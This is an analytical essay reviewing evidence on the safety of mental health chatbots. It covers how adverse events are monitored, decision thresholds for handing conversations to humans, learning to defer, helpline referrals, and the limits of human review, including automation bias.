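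Privacy is a good reason for companies to be cautious about sharing chatbot logs. People tell chatbots things they haven't told their families, and removing a name does not make such a conversation anonymous. A less respectable reason is that an outsider who reads the logs may find something embarrassing to the company.

By the time a study appears, the model it examined is often out of date. Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured the time from the release of the newest model a study named to the study's publication. The average gap grew from four months in early 2023 to eighteen in mid-2026. Researchers switched to newer models, but at only about half the pace needed to stop the gap from widening.

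Bin Tareaf and colleagues doubt that the slowness of careful trials explains why there is so little good research. Of the randomised trials that named a model, 62 percent had tested a family that its developer no longer updates. The trials that named a current family were no further behind than other kinds of study. This suggests that trial teams are choosing old models and could choose newer ones, although only 22 trials named a current family. The 62 percent may also be too high, because the analysis puts "ChatGPT" and GPT-3.5 in one family. A trial whose abstract mentioned only "ChatGPT" could be counted as outdated even if participants had used a newer model. This is often impossible to check, because half of the randomised trials didn't report which version they used.

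Therabot's trial results came out in 2025, but Olisaeloka and colleagues describe it as built on Falcon-7B and LLaMA 2-70B, two models from 2023. Newer models respond better to plain statements of danger, so trials of older models may make chatbots look worse than they now are. These trials may also miss new mistakes that newer models make.

### Planning for a surprise

Researchers can't plan tests for situations they haven't foreseen. Clinical trials make this worse by requiring teams to register their outcomes in advance. That rule is good for measuring benefit because it prevents teams from picking whichever result looks best, but it also steers their attention towards what they already had in mind.

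A team can still plan to look for failures without knowing which ones it will find. During Therabot's trial, clinicians read all of the chatbot's replies. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that staff contacted participants thirteen times to correct something, such as inappropriate medical advice. This is how the team found the advice on sexually transmitted disease. If the trial had relied on questionnaires, it would probably have recorded the participants who received that advice as satisfied users.

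Researchers can read every conversation in a study with a few hundred participants. Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that this can work at the scale of a commercial product, where companies have to rely on reports and automatic flags. Woebot's monitoring of that kind is the best documented.

### Woebot's 1.5 million users

In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences report, Woebot Health founder Alison Darcy writes that Woebot engaged with more than 1.5 million people and that the company detected no serious adverse events. It also detected no "unanticipated adverse device events", a regulatory term for serious, unexpected harm linked to a device. If none of those 1.5 million people had actually had a serious event, the rule of three would put the rate below 1 in 500,000, which would be an excellent record.

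The monitoring was far more thorough than anything most of the reviewed studies describe. A safety committee met regularly. It consisted of the company's chief clinical officer, its vice president of regulatory affairs, and a paid physician from outside the company, who chaired it. A head of device vigilance investigated possible events and kept a safety database, with help from a statistician, research assistants and project managers. They learned of events in three ways:

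- Users wrote in by email, phoned or used the app's support function.
- Participants answered follow-up surveys.
- Staff reviewed transcripts in which the software had detected concerning language.

Staff had 24 hours to report a serious event after learning of it. In its research studies, the company also had people label users' messages to check how many the detector missed and how many it wrongly flagged, though Darcy doesn't give the results.

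Even so, the count of zero must have missed serious events. Trials normally count any death or hospital admission as a serious adverse event, whatever the cause. Suppose each of the 1.5 million people used Woebot for only two weeks, and only 1 in 1,000 would normally go into hospital in a year, which is far below the real rate. About 58 would still have been admitted during their two weeks by coincidence. The company evidently didn't hear about them. Darcy may have meant only events that Woebot contributed to, but the company couldn't have ruled out a contribution without learning of the event.

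All three channels have gaps. A user who dies can't send an email, and a user in hospital may not think the app contributed. Follow-up surveys are mostly used in studies, so probably few of the 1.5 million got one. Staff reviewed only the transcripts the detector had flagged, so they could find false alarms but not misses. They might never have seen a conversation like the one in the BBC's test, in which Woebot missed a child's report of rape.

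The trial with teenagers allows a small check on the detector, which searched for phrases on a preset list, according to the trial's published protocol. It went off three times, for one teenager who wanted help for a friend, another who wanted to be sure of getting a gift card, and a third who had typed that their hair was "dyed". It missed both adverse events in that group, worsening anxiety and intrusive thoughts, which the researchers heard about from parents. The company had no arrangement to phone the parents of its ordinary users.

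The rule of three can account for events that go unnoticed. If a company hears of a share d of serious events, and hears of none among n users, the upper bound on the rate of such events is about 3/(n × d). If Woebot Health heard of 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 5,000, and up to 300 users could have been seriously harmed. The 1 in 100 figure is invented, and Darcy's account doesn't give enough information to work out the real share.

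Her record is still some evidence. If Woebot had often pushed people into crisis, some of them or their families would probably have complained, sued or gone to the press, as people have over general-purpose chatbots. So it's fair to conclude that Woebot did not cause disasters on an easily visible scale. But clinicians wrote Woebot's replies, so this evidence doesn't apply to a chatbot that composes its own.

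### What monitoring costs

Darcy describes this partly as a warning. The procedures were meant for a device that posed no significant risk, yet they went far beyond what ethics committees usually ask of research. She writes that when doing the right thing is "prohibitively expensive and painfully slow", people may be tempted to act as if they weren't regulated. She wants the requirements to match the risk.

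She has an interest in saying so, since her company paid the bill, but the incentive she describes is real. A company that looks carefully for harm will find some, and then has to investigate and perhaps report it. A competitor that calls its chatbot a wellness product and doesn't look for harm can truthfully say it knows of none. Customers who compare the two may well prefer the competitor's product.

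*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports a pilot of a generative chatbot in which 8 percent of participants set off an automatic safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours, and by the criteria they had set beforehand, none of these people needed a call. If the same share of 1.5 million users set off one alert each, and each alert took five minutes to review, staff would spend 10,000 hours on reviews and would still see only what the software flagged.

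Reading a random sample takes much less time, because the time needed doesn't depend on how many users there are. At the same five minutes each, 3,000 conversations take 250 hours. If reviewers find no serious failures, they can put the rate below about 1 in 1,000 conversations, including kinds of failure that no alert was written to catch. This wouldn't rule out rare disasters, but it would be more evidence than most companies have published.

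### What better evidence would look like

Researchers should decide before a study starts what they will count as harm. Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist who also contributed to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences report, lists suicide, treatment-induced psychosis, and worsening depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that an FDA advisory committee has recommended definitions written specifically for AI. Any list of harms also needs an open category for unexpected events, because it would otherwise miss them, as test plans do.

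Researchers need to count bad replies separately from harm to patients. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study of an LLM that advised clinicians in sixteen Kenyan clinics. The LLM made actively harmful recommendations in 7.8 percent of encounters, but follow-up confirmed no cases of patient harm. A team that counted only patient outcomes would have had no harm to report and would have missed a fault that might hurt a future patient.

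Audits of real conversations should draw a random sample that includes conversations no detector flagged, and people from outside the company should read at least part of it. Because some situations are rare, auditors could also read extra conversations from groups where trouble is more likely, such as users who say they have stopped taking a medicine. Software can help with these audits. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* presents one such tool and argues that oversight should be continuous and independent. But automated reviewers are most reliable on the dangers they are set up to detect, so people still need to read the random sample.

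Shared incident reports would help most with unforeseen situations. If six companies each received one complaint about a chatbot that cheered on a manic user, each might reasonably treat it as a fluke, but anyone who saw all six would suspect a pattern. For now, some of these incidents are made public by the press, and *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* reviews that coverage. Journalists hear mainly about the most dramatic cases, and their stories can't establish how common such cases are or whether the chatbot was to blame. A shared register would be good for finding new kinds of failure, but it would also be poor for measuring their rates, because not everyone reports incidents and the number of users is often secret.

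Researchers need to know what happens without the chatbot to judge whether a rate is acceptable, which is why Levenson asked for a comparison with human therapists. The trial with teenagers made that comparison but was far too small to detect a difference in serious harm. For many users the alternative to a chatbot is a waiting list, so some trials should also include a waiting-list group.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* shows that a much bigger trial is practical. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in Kenya in under three months and randomly assigned their clinicians to work with or without an LLM. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the LLM group and 2.0 percent in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Independent reviewers of the adverse events found no sign of a safety problem. No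 serious event was attributed to the LLM among 4,693 patients, so the rule of three puts the rate of such events below about 1 in 1,600. The trial tested clinicians who had an LLM's help, so it doesn't show what would happen to patients who had only a chatbot, but a chatbot trial could use most of the same design.

Large trials will still be out of date when published unless they allow for new models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that teams treat the model as a replaceable part, choose the newest one when they register the trial, and always report the version. A team that changes models partway through would have to analyse each model's results separately, with smaller groups and wider bounds on each estimate.

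Parts of this existed in 2026. Olisaeloka and colleagues mention MindBench AI, a platform for comparing mental health tools, and VERA-MH, a framework for testing how chatbots detect and respond to suicide risk. Neither collects reports of what happened to users. The UK's medicines and devices regulator has guidance on reporting adverse events from digital mental health products, but the reviewers think it needs adapting for chatbots that work without a clinician. In August 2026, *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* still called for a public register where patients, families and health workers could report harm, as they can for medicines, and for an independent research fund to which technology companies might contribute.

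## When should a conversation pass to a human?

Companies can't wait for a public register before deciding which conversations a person should take over. They can fail to escalate a conversation that needs a person, which causes a loss M, or hand one over needlessly, which causes a loss F.

### The handover threshold

Let p be the probability that a user needs a human. If the chatbot keeps the conversation, the expected cost is p × M. If it hands over, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Handing over is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

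p > F / (F + M)

If missing a case that needs a human is five times as bad as a needless handover, the chatbot should hand over when the probability that a human is needed exceeds 1/(1 + 5), or one in six. If a missed case is 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1 percent.

Medical statisticians use the same rule to judge diagnostic tests. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 percent. He must think that missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a company whose chatbot hands over at a fixed probability has chosen how heavily to weigh a missed handover against an unnecessary one, even if nobody there discussed it.

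Reasonable people choose very different ratios. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* considers thresholds from 5 to 30 percent for sending a sample to an expert. At 5 percent, a missed cancer counts about 19 times as much as a needless check, and at 30 percent only 2.3 times as much. Zheng and colleagues chose 5 to 1 for their escalation audit, although their scoring also rewards correct decisions, which raises the threshold to 25 percent. They say that the ratio estimates neither clinical harm nor staffing costs, but it did affect their results. At 1 to 1, their added layer of rules made two of the five models slightly worse, while at 3 to 1 or more it improved all five.

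More data would help to estimate the harm from missed cases and from needless handovers, but it can't settle how to weigh one against the other, because the harms fall on different people. The user and the user's family bear most of the harm from a missed case. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot, but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, before her death. A needless handover takes away some of the user's privacy and may lead to an alarming phone call. It also takes up staff time and keeps other users waiting. The company pays the staff but often pays nothing for a missed case unless somebody sues, so it has a reason to put less weight on missed cases than its users would. Users also differ from one another, and someone who has had police at the door after an earlier crisis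 may dread a needless handover far more than someone who hasn't.

### When most alarms are false

When 150 of 100,000 conversations need a human, the imaginary detector with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity raises about 5,100 alarms, and only one in 38 is real. If a missed case is five times as bad as a needless handover, at least one in six would have to be real for the company to hand a user over just because this detector has fired, so it shouldn't. A missed case would have to be at least 37 times as bad as a needless handover to justify it.

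The company doesn't have to ignore the alarm, because "handing over" can mean several things, and each has its own F. In this table the ratios are invented:

| Response to an alarm | How many times worse a missed case is than doing this needlessly | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot asks a direct question about safety | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| A clinician reads the conversation | 200 | 0.5% |
| A clinician phones the user | 30 | 3.2% |
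| A clinician asks the police to check on the user | 5 | 17% |

If the chance that the alarm is real is 2.6 percent, the company should ask the user the question and have a clinician read the conversation, but should not phone yet. The user's answer and the clinician's reading then raise or lower the probability for the next decision.

Even reading the alarms takes a lot of staff. Guan and colleagues report that the Chinese doctors in their study answered 40 to 60 follow-up inquiries in a shift. At 50 a shift, the roughly 5,100 alarms would take about 103 shifts. If the 100,000 conversations took place in one week, the company would need about 15 clinicians a day just to read the alarms.

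Few studies with real users have tried handing conversations to a human. Of the 11 studies that Elbarbary and colleagues reviewed, only one used a chatbot designed to fit into an existing clinical workflow. A newer study, *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026), describes in much more detail how clinicians responded to alerts from Sona, a generative wellbeing chatbot. Its second phase enrolled 650 US adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. An alert could come from a questionnaire item about self-harm or being better off dead, or from an LLM that read each conversation after it had ended.

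In 30 days, 172 of the 650 people set off 284 alerts. Only 50 of these came from conversations, but at that rate 100,000 similar users would produce about 7,700 conversation alerts a month. The clinicians worked around the clock from Monday to Friday. The app could give its questionnaire during those hours, but users could disclose something at any time, and 8 of the 50 conversation alerts came at the weekend.

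The clinicians completed 71 risk assessments. Thirty were negative, 40 found recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt but no current suicidal thoughts, and one found current suicidal thoughts. Whether most of these alerts were false depends on who counts as needing a human. If only the person with current suicidal thoughts did, one of the 71 assessments was justified, but if the other 40 people did too, 41 were.

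A better detector helps a great deal. On a separate set of conversations that experts had labelled, Sona's detector caught all 58 cases of active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged 2 of 309 harmless ones. At that accuracy, it would raise about 650 false alarms in the 100,000 conversations, and nearly one alarm in five would be real, just above the one-in-six threshold. But the harmless set left out ambiguous conversations, which probably cause many of the false alarms in real use.

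Too many false alarms can also cause alarm fatigue, in which people respond slowly or carelessly because they rarely see a real alarm. Zheng and colleagues warn about this because their rules escalated patients who denied suicidal thoughts or had them only in the past, and one whose rash had "no blisters". Sona's system guarded against it by prompting clinicians until they had recorded an outcome for every alert. They did so, but recording every outcome is easier with a few hundred alerts than with thousands.

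### Users who stop confiding

A needless handover can also make the next real problem harder to detect. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues surveyed 53 US adults who had turned to an AI chatbot during a mental health crisis. A third had done so because they feared people would judge them, and about a quarter because they didn't want to burden anyone. Passing these users to a human puts them in the situation they were trying to avoid.

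Abrupt redirection can also feel like rejection. Users in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) describe scripted refusals and referrals this way, and describe having to "fight with AI to get empathy". A user who learns which words trigger the script can avoid them next time. The detector's sensitivity then falls for that user, and F should include some of the later misses. Nobody can yet measure this effect, because users who hide a problem leave researchers little to count.

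Sona's users were more positive. Glasner and colleagues interviewed seven people who had set off an alert, and several were glad that a real person had called. One said it "made me respect the app more". The seven had agreed to a paid interview, so the sample may be missing people who resented the call. Those interviewed were also surprised by the call, although the app had told them that someone might phone. One suggested a separate page at sign-up, outside the terms of service, saying that staff might call. Adding this page would take almost no effort and might make a needless call less alarming.

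### Why the rule fails for unforeseen situations

The threshold is useful only if someone can estimate p. For suicidal messages, companies can roughly estimate it from past conversations. For the man who feels wonderful on three hours' sleep, nobody at the company has counted how many such messages come from people with mania. One employee might guess 1 in 500 and another 1 in 3. With a threshold of 1 in 6, the first would leave him with the chatbot and the second would hand him over to a human, and the formula can't show which guess is right.

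The false-alarm calculation also fails, because nobody has tested the detector on mania, and its sensitivity to mania could be 90 percent or zero. M is uncertain too, because the company hasn't considered what might happen to him.

Better models may not fully solve this, because the conversation may not contain enough information. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) points out that people who are manic or paranoid may not realise they are ill. They may come to a chatbot to discuss a grand plan or a persecutor, not their mental health. Recognising the illness usually takes some knowledge of their history, which a relative or a regular doctor might have but a chatbot typically doesn't.

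### Triggers that don't require a diagnosis

A company can also hand a conversation to a human based on features that software can check without working out what is wrong. None of these triggers requires estimating p, and each would handle the three-hour sleeper differently.

Suppose a sleep chatbot may only teach lessons about falling asleep and staying asleep, and must pass any other request to staff. If a user asks how to use his extra hours, staff would probably see his message, because LLMs are fairly good at checking a message against a written list of purposes. The same rule would also send staff requests for pasta recipes, so the company could let the chatbot decline requests that have nothing to do with health and pass on the other requests that aren't on its list.

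Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, set a limit of this kind before any patient used AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot. They excluded people whose main complaint was about their mental health because they had not tested AMIE on psychiatric problems. This is a good reason for a limit because it depends on what the team had tested, so nobody has to predict how AMIE would fail.

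A request for a human is the simplest trigger. It works for any problem the user recognises, including ones the company never thought of. Brodeur and colleagues similarly made a patient's request to end the session one of four reasons for stopping a conversation. But neither rule would help the three-hour sleeper, who feels better than ever and has no reason to ask.

A check for conflicting or missing facts might flag him. Suppose he joined because he couldn't sleep and was exhausted. Software that compares his message with his sign-up form could detect that he is sleeping even less and now feels wonderful, without connecting this with mania. If he left the form blank, the chatbot could ask about recent changes in his mood and pass the conversation to a human if he didn't answer. But the check could also flag users whose circumstances have changed for good reasons, such as someone whose insomnia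 has improved. Missing facts are also hard for software to identify. In Zheng and colleagues' audit, only half of the flags for missing information were right.

A limit on conversation length would miss someone with mania who sends a single cheerful message. It might catch him if he wrote at four in the morning for five nights running, as he could well do. There is some reason to worry about long conversations in general. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which LLMs took on more responsibility and more professional roles as mental health conversations went on.

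A message limit should bring in a person, not just end the conversation. In *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, Hepburn describes testing an older version of Claude by telling it that she was suicidal and needed help right away. It replied that she had reached her message limit until one o'clock.

Random review gives him little protection, since if staff read 1 percent of conversations, they have a 1 percent chance of reading his. But if 200 users like him write in over a year, staff have an 87 percent chance of reading at least one of their conversations, and the company can then prepare for the rest. This works only if the sample is random. Sona's clinicians searched conversations for missed suicidal thoughts and found none, but they read only the conversations of people who had already set off an alert or reported such thoughts on the questionnaire.

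The surest rule is to hand over every patient. A physician watched each AMIE conversation and could stop it for any potential clinical harm, not just harms on a list, but never needed to. Every patient then spoke to the physician and saw a clinician at the clinic within five days, which would have given staff a second and third chance to notice a problem like the three-hour sleeper's. But handing over everyone takes at least as much of a physician's time as having no chatbot, so it suits a trial or a product's first few months.

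With most of these triggers, a company can estimate beforehand how many handovers it will have to staff. For example, reading 1 percent of 100,000 conversations at five minutes each takes about 83 hours. But the company can't estimate how many people this will help, so it still has to make a value judgement about how much staff time to spend on dangers that nobody has identified.

### Learning to defer

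Developers can also train a model on examples to decide when to answer and when to pass a case to a human. This method, called learning to defer, takes into account how well the human performs on similar cases, whereas a confidence threshold accounts only for how well the model performs.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a version of the underlying rule. It concerns AI agents that can pass work to a more capable agent, but the algebra works equally well for a chatbot and a clinician. Let b be the chance that the model is right, q the chance that the human is right, γ the cost of asking the human and L the cost of an error. If the model has no further work to pay for, it should hand over when:

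b < q − γ/L

Suppose asking costs one-twentieth as much as an error, so γ/L is 0.05. The other figures here are also invented:

| Message to the sleep chatbot | b | q | q − γ/L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question about a new tablet | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Hand over |
| A message in Spanish, when the clinician on duty reads little Spanish | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Model answers |
| An ordinary complaint of insomnia | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.92 | Model answers |

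With a confidence threshold of 0.7, the chatbot would hand over both the question about the tablet and the message in Spanish, although handing over the Spanish message would make a mistake more likely. The best solution for that user would be a clinician who reads Spanish.

The necessary data is hard to get. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes that developers have training examples labelled with correct answers and records of the experts' decisions on those examples. It also assumes that the mix of cases stays the same once the system is in use. Its method doesn't cover missing labels, or experts who are unavailable or whose behaviour changes.

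Clinical chatbots seldom meet these conditions. Clinicians usually see only the conversations that software has flagged, so there is no record of what they would have done with the rest. Often nobody finds out what happened to the user, so nobody knows which decision was right. The important cases are also rare. A model trained on Sona's 71 assessments from the study's second phase would have only one example of someone with current suicidal thoughts. Noora Health may have better data than most because its nurses answer every message from families in India, but someone would still have to judge which answers were right.

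Clinicians' performance also varies over a shift and with the length of the queue. Researchers have begun to work on both problems. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts whose performance changes, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with experts who already have too much to do. Unforeseen situations are harder because the training data contain no examples to show whether the model or the human would handle them better.

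A handover can fail even when the model is right to make it. Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, point out that the human then has to decide without help from the system. The system in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) sends guidance with each uncertain case. This could save a clinician from reading forty messages, but if the guidance described a user who sleeps three hours a night only as satisfied, it might do more harm than sending nothing.

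### A helpline number is not a handover

Many chatbots respond to danger by showing a helpline number. This is a referral, because the user still has to make the call. In a handover, a particular person learns about the user, knows some of what the user said and takes responsibility for the next step. Since January 2026, according to Nepal and colleagues, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but not to hand them over. Because a referral costs a company almost nothing, the company is likely to overuse referrals and make too few handovers.

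There is very little evidence on how often people follow a chatbot's referral. None of Ajmani and colleagues' 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept suggesting one. One person found the repeated suggestion frustrating and went to sleep. Some respondents did seek other human help, with 20 percent seeking professional care afterwards and 18 percent talking to a friend, relative or other peer. But the sample was small and not random, only four people had turned to the chatbot while actively suicidal, and the researchers didn't see the conversations. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that no research has examined whether young people use the resources that chatbots recommend.

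Many people don't follow referrals from humans either. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* describes a study in which 41.9 percent of 654 US callers followed through after crisis-line staff referred them to health care. The rate was 77 percent among callers already in treatment and 26 percent among the others. In *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking*, 120 of 247 young people said they had contacted the service or person that a counsellor recommended by chat. Both groups had chosen to talk to a human, so the rates for chatbot users may well be lower.

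How a chatbot responds when a user refuses help therefore matters a great deal. In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. All the chatbots recommended help at the start, nearly always in the first reply. They did better than the chatbots in research covered by *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), which spotted distress well but frequently failed to refer users to resources.

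The chatbots differed widely in how they responded once the user had refused help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.9 refusals but asked about the user's safety in only 2 percent of its replies. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety every time but almost always stopped recommending help after one refusal, although it usually raised the subject again later. In all five pairs of old and new versions, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner. The chatbots asked what was stopping the user from seeking outside help in only 2 percent of the replies that urged it. The reason matters because a user who fears the cost of an ambulance needs a different answer from one who fears that her mother will find out. Nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be, and the scripted user never softened or explained a refusal, as a real person might.

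OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that falls between a referral and a handover. Adults can nominate a friend, relative or caregiver, and if software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained staff then review the situation, aiming to do so within an hour. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short message with the general reason but no details of the chat. Users don't have to ask for help themselves, but the contact may be untrained or asleep. The feature also doesn't help people who haven't set it up, and someone who turned to a chatbot to avoid burdening friends may be reluctant to nominate one.

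Even after a full handover, clinicians often fail to reach the user. Sona's clinicians began trying to contact people an average of about 11 minutes after an alert, but reached only 31 percent of those who set off alerts in the first phase and 42 percent in the second, when they could also send text messages. More than half of the people they never reached in the second phase kept talking to the chatbot.

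This raises the threshold, because F/(F + M) assumes that a handover always prevents the harm. If it does so only a share r of the time, the threshold becomes F/(F + r × M). With a ratio of 5 to 1 and r at 0.42, it rises from one in six to about one in three. r is probably lower still, since reaching someone doesn't guarantee that the conversation helps. A company with a poor service would do better to improve it than to hand over fewer people, which is what the formula implies if taken literally.

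The one person with suicidal thoughts at the time of the assessment had also set off an alert at the start of the study. That alert worked as designed, but staff tried phone, email and text messages without success, and no clinician reached the person for a month. The person then set off another alert, did not answer the phone but replied to a text, and described a concrete plan. A clinician called the county crisis service, and police went to see the person, who denied any intent.

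## How well does human oversight work, and when could it be reduced?

Sona's clinicians read conversations only after they had ended, so they couldn't stop a bad reply from reaching a user. Other arrangements involve a person earlier, which can prevent more harm but takes more staff and may leave users waiting.

### Before, during or after the reply

When replies need approval before sending, the chatbot drafts each one and a clinician reads it, edits it if necessary and sends it. Only this arrangement can keep users from ever seeing a bad reply. Some hospitals use it to answer messages from patients on online portals. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of LLMs that draft these replies. The drafts often scored as well as replies written by clinicians. In live pilots, though, clinicians made little use of the drafts and nearly always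 had to edit them before sending. Many clinicians felt that the drafts eased their workload, but measured time savings were inconsistent. Clinicians who have to understand the patient's message, check a draft and fix it may not save much time compared with writing the reply themselves.

With live monitoring, a clinician watches the conversation and can interrupt it, as a physician did in the AMIE study. The user may see one bad reply before the clinician can step in to prevent another.

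When review happens afterwards, staff read finished conversations and contact users if something went wrong. Staff can correct bad advice only if they reach the user before the user acts on it, but they can also fix the fault for later users. This is by far the cheapest arrangement for a large service, because staff can read a sample of conversations instead of all of them.

Approval has another drawback in mental health care because it delays every reply until somebody has read the draft, including the great majority for which the draft was fine. Someone who writes to a chatbot at three in the morning has to wait, whereas the other two arrangements give an immediate answer.

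### The Therabot trial

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) describes the best-documented case of people supervising a generative therapy chatbot, Therabot. The researchers recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot and put the rest on a waiting list. The Therabot group received daily prompts to use the chatbot for four weeks, then could use it without prompts for another four. Participants in this group sent an average of 260 messages each.

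Symptoms of all three conditions improved more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth reports average reductions of 31 percent in anxiety symptoms and, among people at risk of an eating disorder, 19 percent in concerns about body image and weight.

Jacobson personally monitored all the messages, according to MedPath. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice.

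Only the 13 corrections reflect mistakes by the chatbot. A participant who mentions suicidal thoughts may need a call from a person even if Therabot replied perfectly, so the other 15 interventions mainly measure how often users needed more than a chatbot.

Therabot's error rate looks low per reply but high per participant. The 106 participants sent about 27,500 messages, so if Therabot replied once to each, staff corrected about one reply in 2,100. But as many as one participant in eight received a reply that staff felt they had to correct. The rate per participant is more relevant to anyone deciding whether to use such a chatbot, because each patient sends many messages.

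Altogether, staff stepped in 28 times for 106 people. At that rate, 100,000 users would need about 26,000 interventions over the same period. A company that sold the same chatbot without supervision would make no interventions. The trial can't show what would happen then, because staff didn't leave any of the cases alone. Some participants would probably have phoned a friend or ignored the bad advice, and some might have come to serious harm.

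The benefits were also measured while staff were reading Therabot's conversations. The 28 staff interventions probably explain little of the average improvement, since most participants can't have had one, but they may be much of the reason nothing terrible happened. Heinz concluded that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health care". This is reasonable, since the trial didn't test Therabot without staff oversight.

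If staff had approved every reply before it was sent, the 13 bad replies they caught would not have reached users. At an assumed 30 seconds each, approving every reply in the trial would take about 230 hours. For 100,000 users, it would take about 217,000 hours, or nearly 700 people working full time for eight weeks, which few companies could sustain.

### What reviewers miss

The quality of supervision depends on the supervisors' attention. At a rate of one error in 2,100 replies, a person who spends 30 seconds on each reply would read for more than 17 hours, on average, between errors. Levenson, who favours keeping humans in the loop for now, acknowledges that people tire and struggle to keep paying attention. Employers could measure how well reviewers stay alert by mixing known bad replies into the queue and counting how many they catch.

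Even an alert reviewer may trust the machine too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. This bias can make people overlook a problem the system didn't flag, or act on wrong advice. The report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions on a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable view of AI.

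Software for approving chatbot replies could easily create the same problem. If approving a draft takes one click but rejecting it means writing a new reply, the clinician has a small incentive to approve any draft she doubts. A button that passes the message to a colleague would remove some of that incentive.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI in pathology, describes a strict way to measure automation bias. Researchers ask people for their own judgement, then show them the system's answer and count how often those who were right switch to a wrong answer. Earlier studies found conflicting evidence on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse.

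*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) made a similar comparison. In the experiment, 46 physicians answered questions both unaided and with an LLM's answer and its cited sources, which produced 736 pairs of answers. The LLM raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But their response to a disagreement changed a great deal when they thought that a cited source supported the LLM:

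| Situation | What the physician did | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, LLM right | Adopted the right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, LLM wrong | Kept the right answer | 92% | 35% |

A supporting source therefore made physicians much better at accepting good advice and much worse at resisting bad advice. Whether it helps overall depends on how often the LLM is right when the two disagree. Call that share x, and leave out cases where both are wrong. With a supporting source, physicians gain 0.77x correct answers per disagreement and lose 0.65(1 − x). Without one, they gain 0.34x and lose 0.08(1 − x). Subtracting the second result from the first gives:

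0.43x − 0.57(1 − x) = x − 0.57

So a supporting source improves the physician's answers only if the LLM is right in more than 57 percent of disagreements. An LLM may well be right that often on ordinary questions. In a situation its training didn't cover, it is more likely to be wrong, and a convincing citation could then lead a physician to drop a correct judgement. This calculation assumes that the source causes the change. But the physicians rated the sources themselves, and part of the difference may arise because those who already believed an answer rated its source generously.

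Clinicians working with an AI don't always do better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, physicians with GPT-4 did better on patient-care tasks than those without it but took longer, and they did not reliably beat GPT-4 alone. The third, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both approaches improved diagnosis, but again clinicians with AI did not reliably beat the AI alone.

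These results weaken the assumption that human oversight makes a system safer by default. They provide less evidence about out-of-scope situations, because researchers can only score cases whose answers they already know. A clinician may help most in cases that nobody would have thought to include in a trial.

Reviewers are good at catching errors they can see on the page. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Omissions are harder to catch because the reviewer must notice that something is missing. In one simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note.

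Many of the worst chatbot failures are omissions. If a man tells a sleep chatbot that he feels wonderful on three hours' sleep and it sends him a list of hobbies, every line of the reply may be true and kind. A tired reviewer will see nothing to correct unless he notices that the chatbot hasn't asked about the man's mood. Reviewers might catch more of these omissions if they had to answer questions such as "What would you want to know about this person?" before seeing the chatbot's draft, because they would have to think about the user first.

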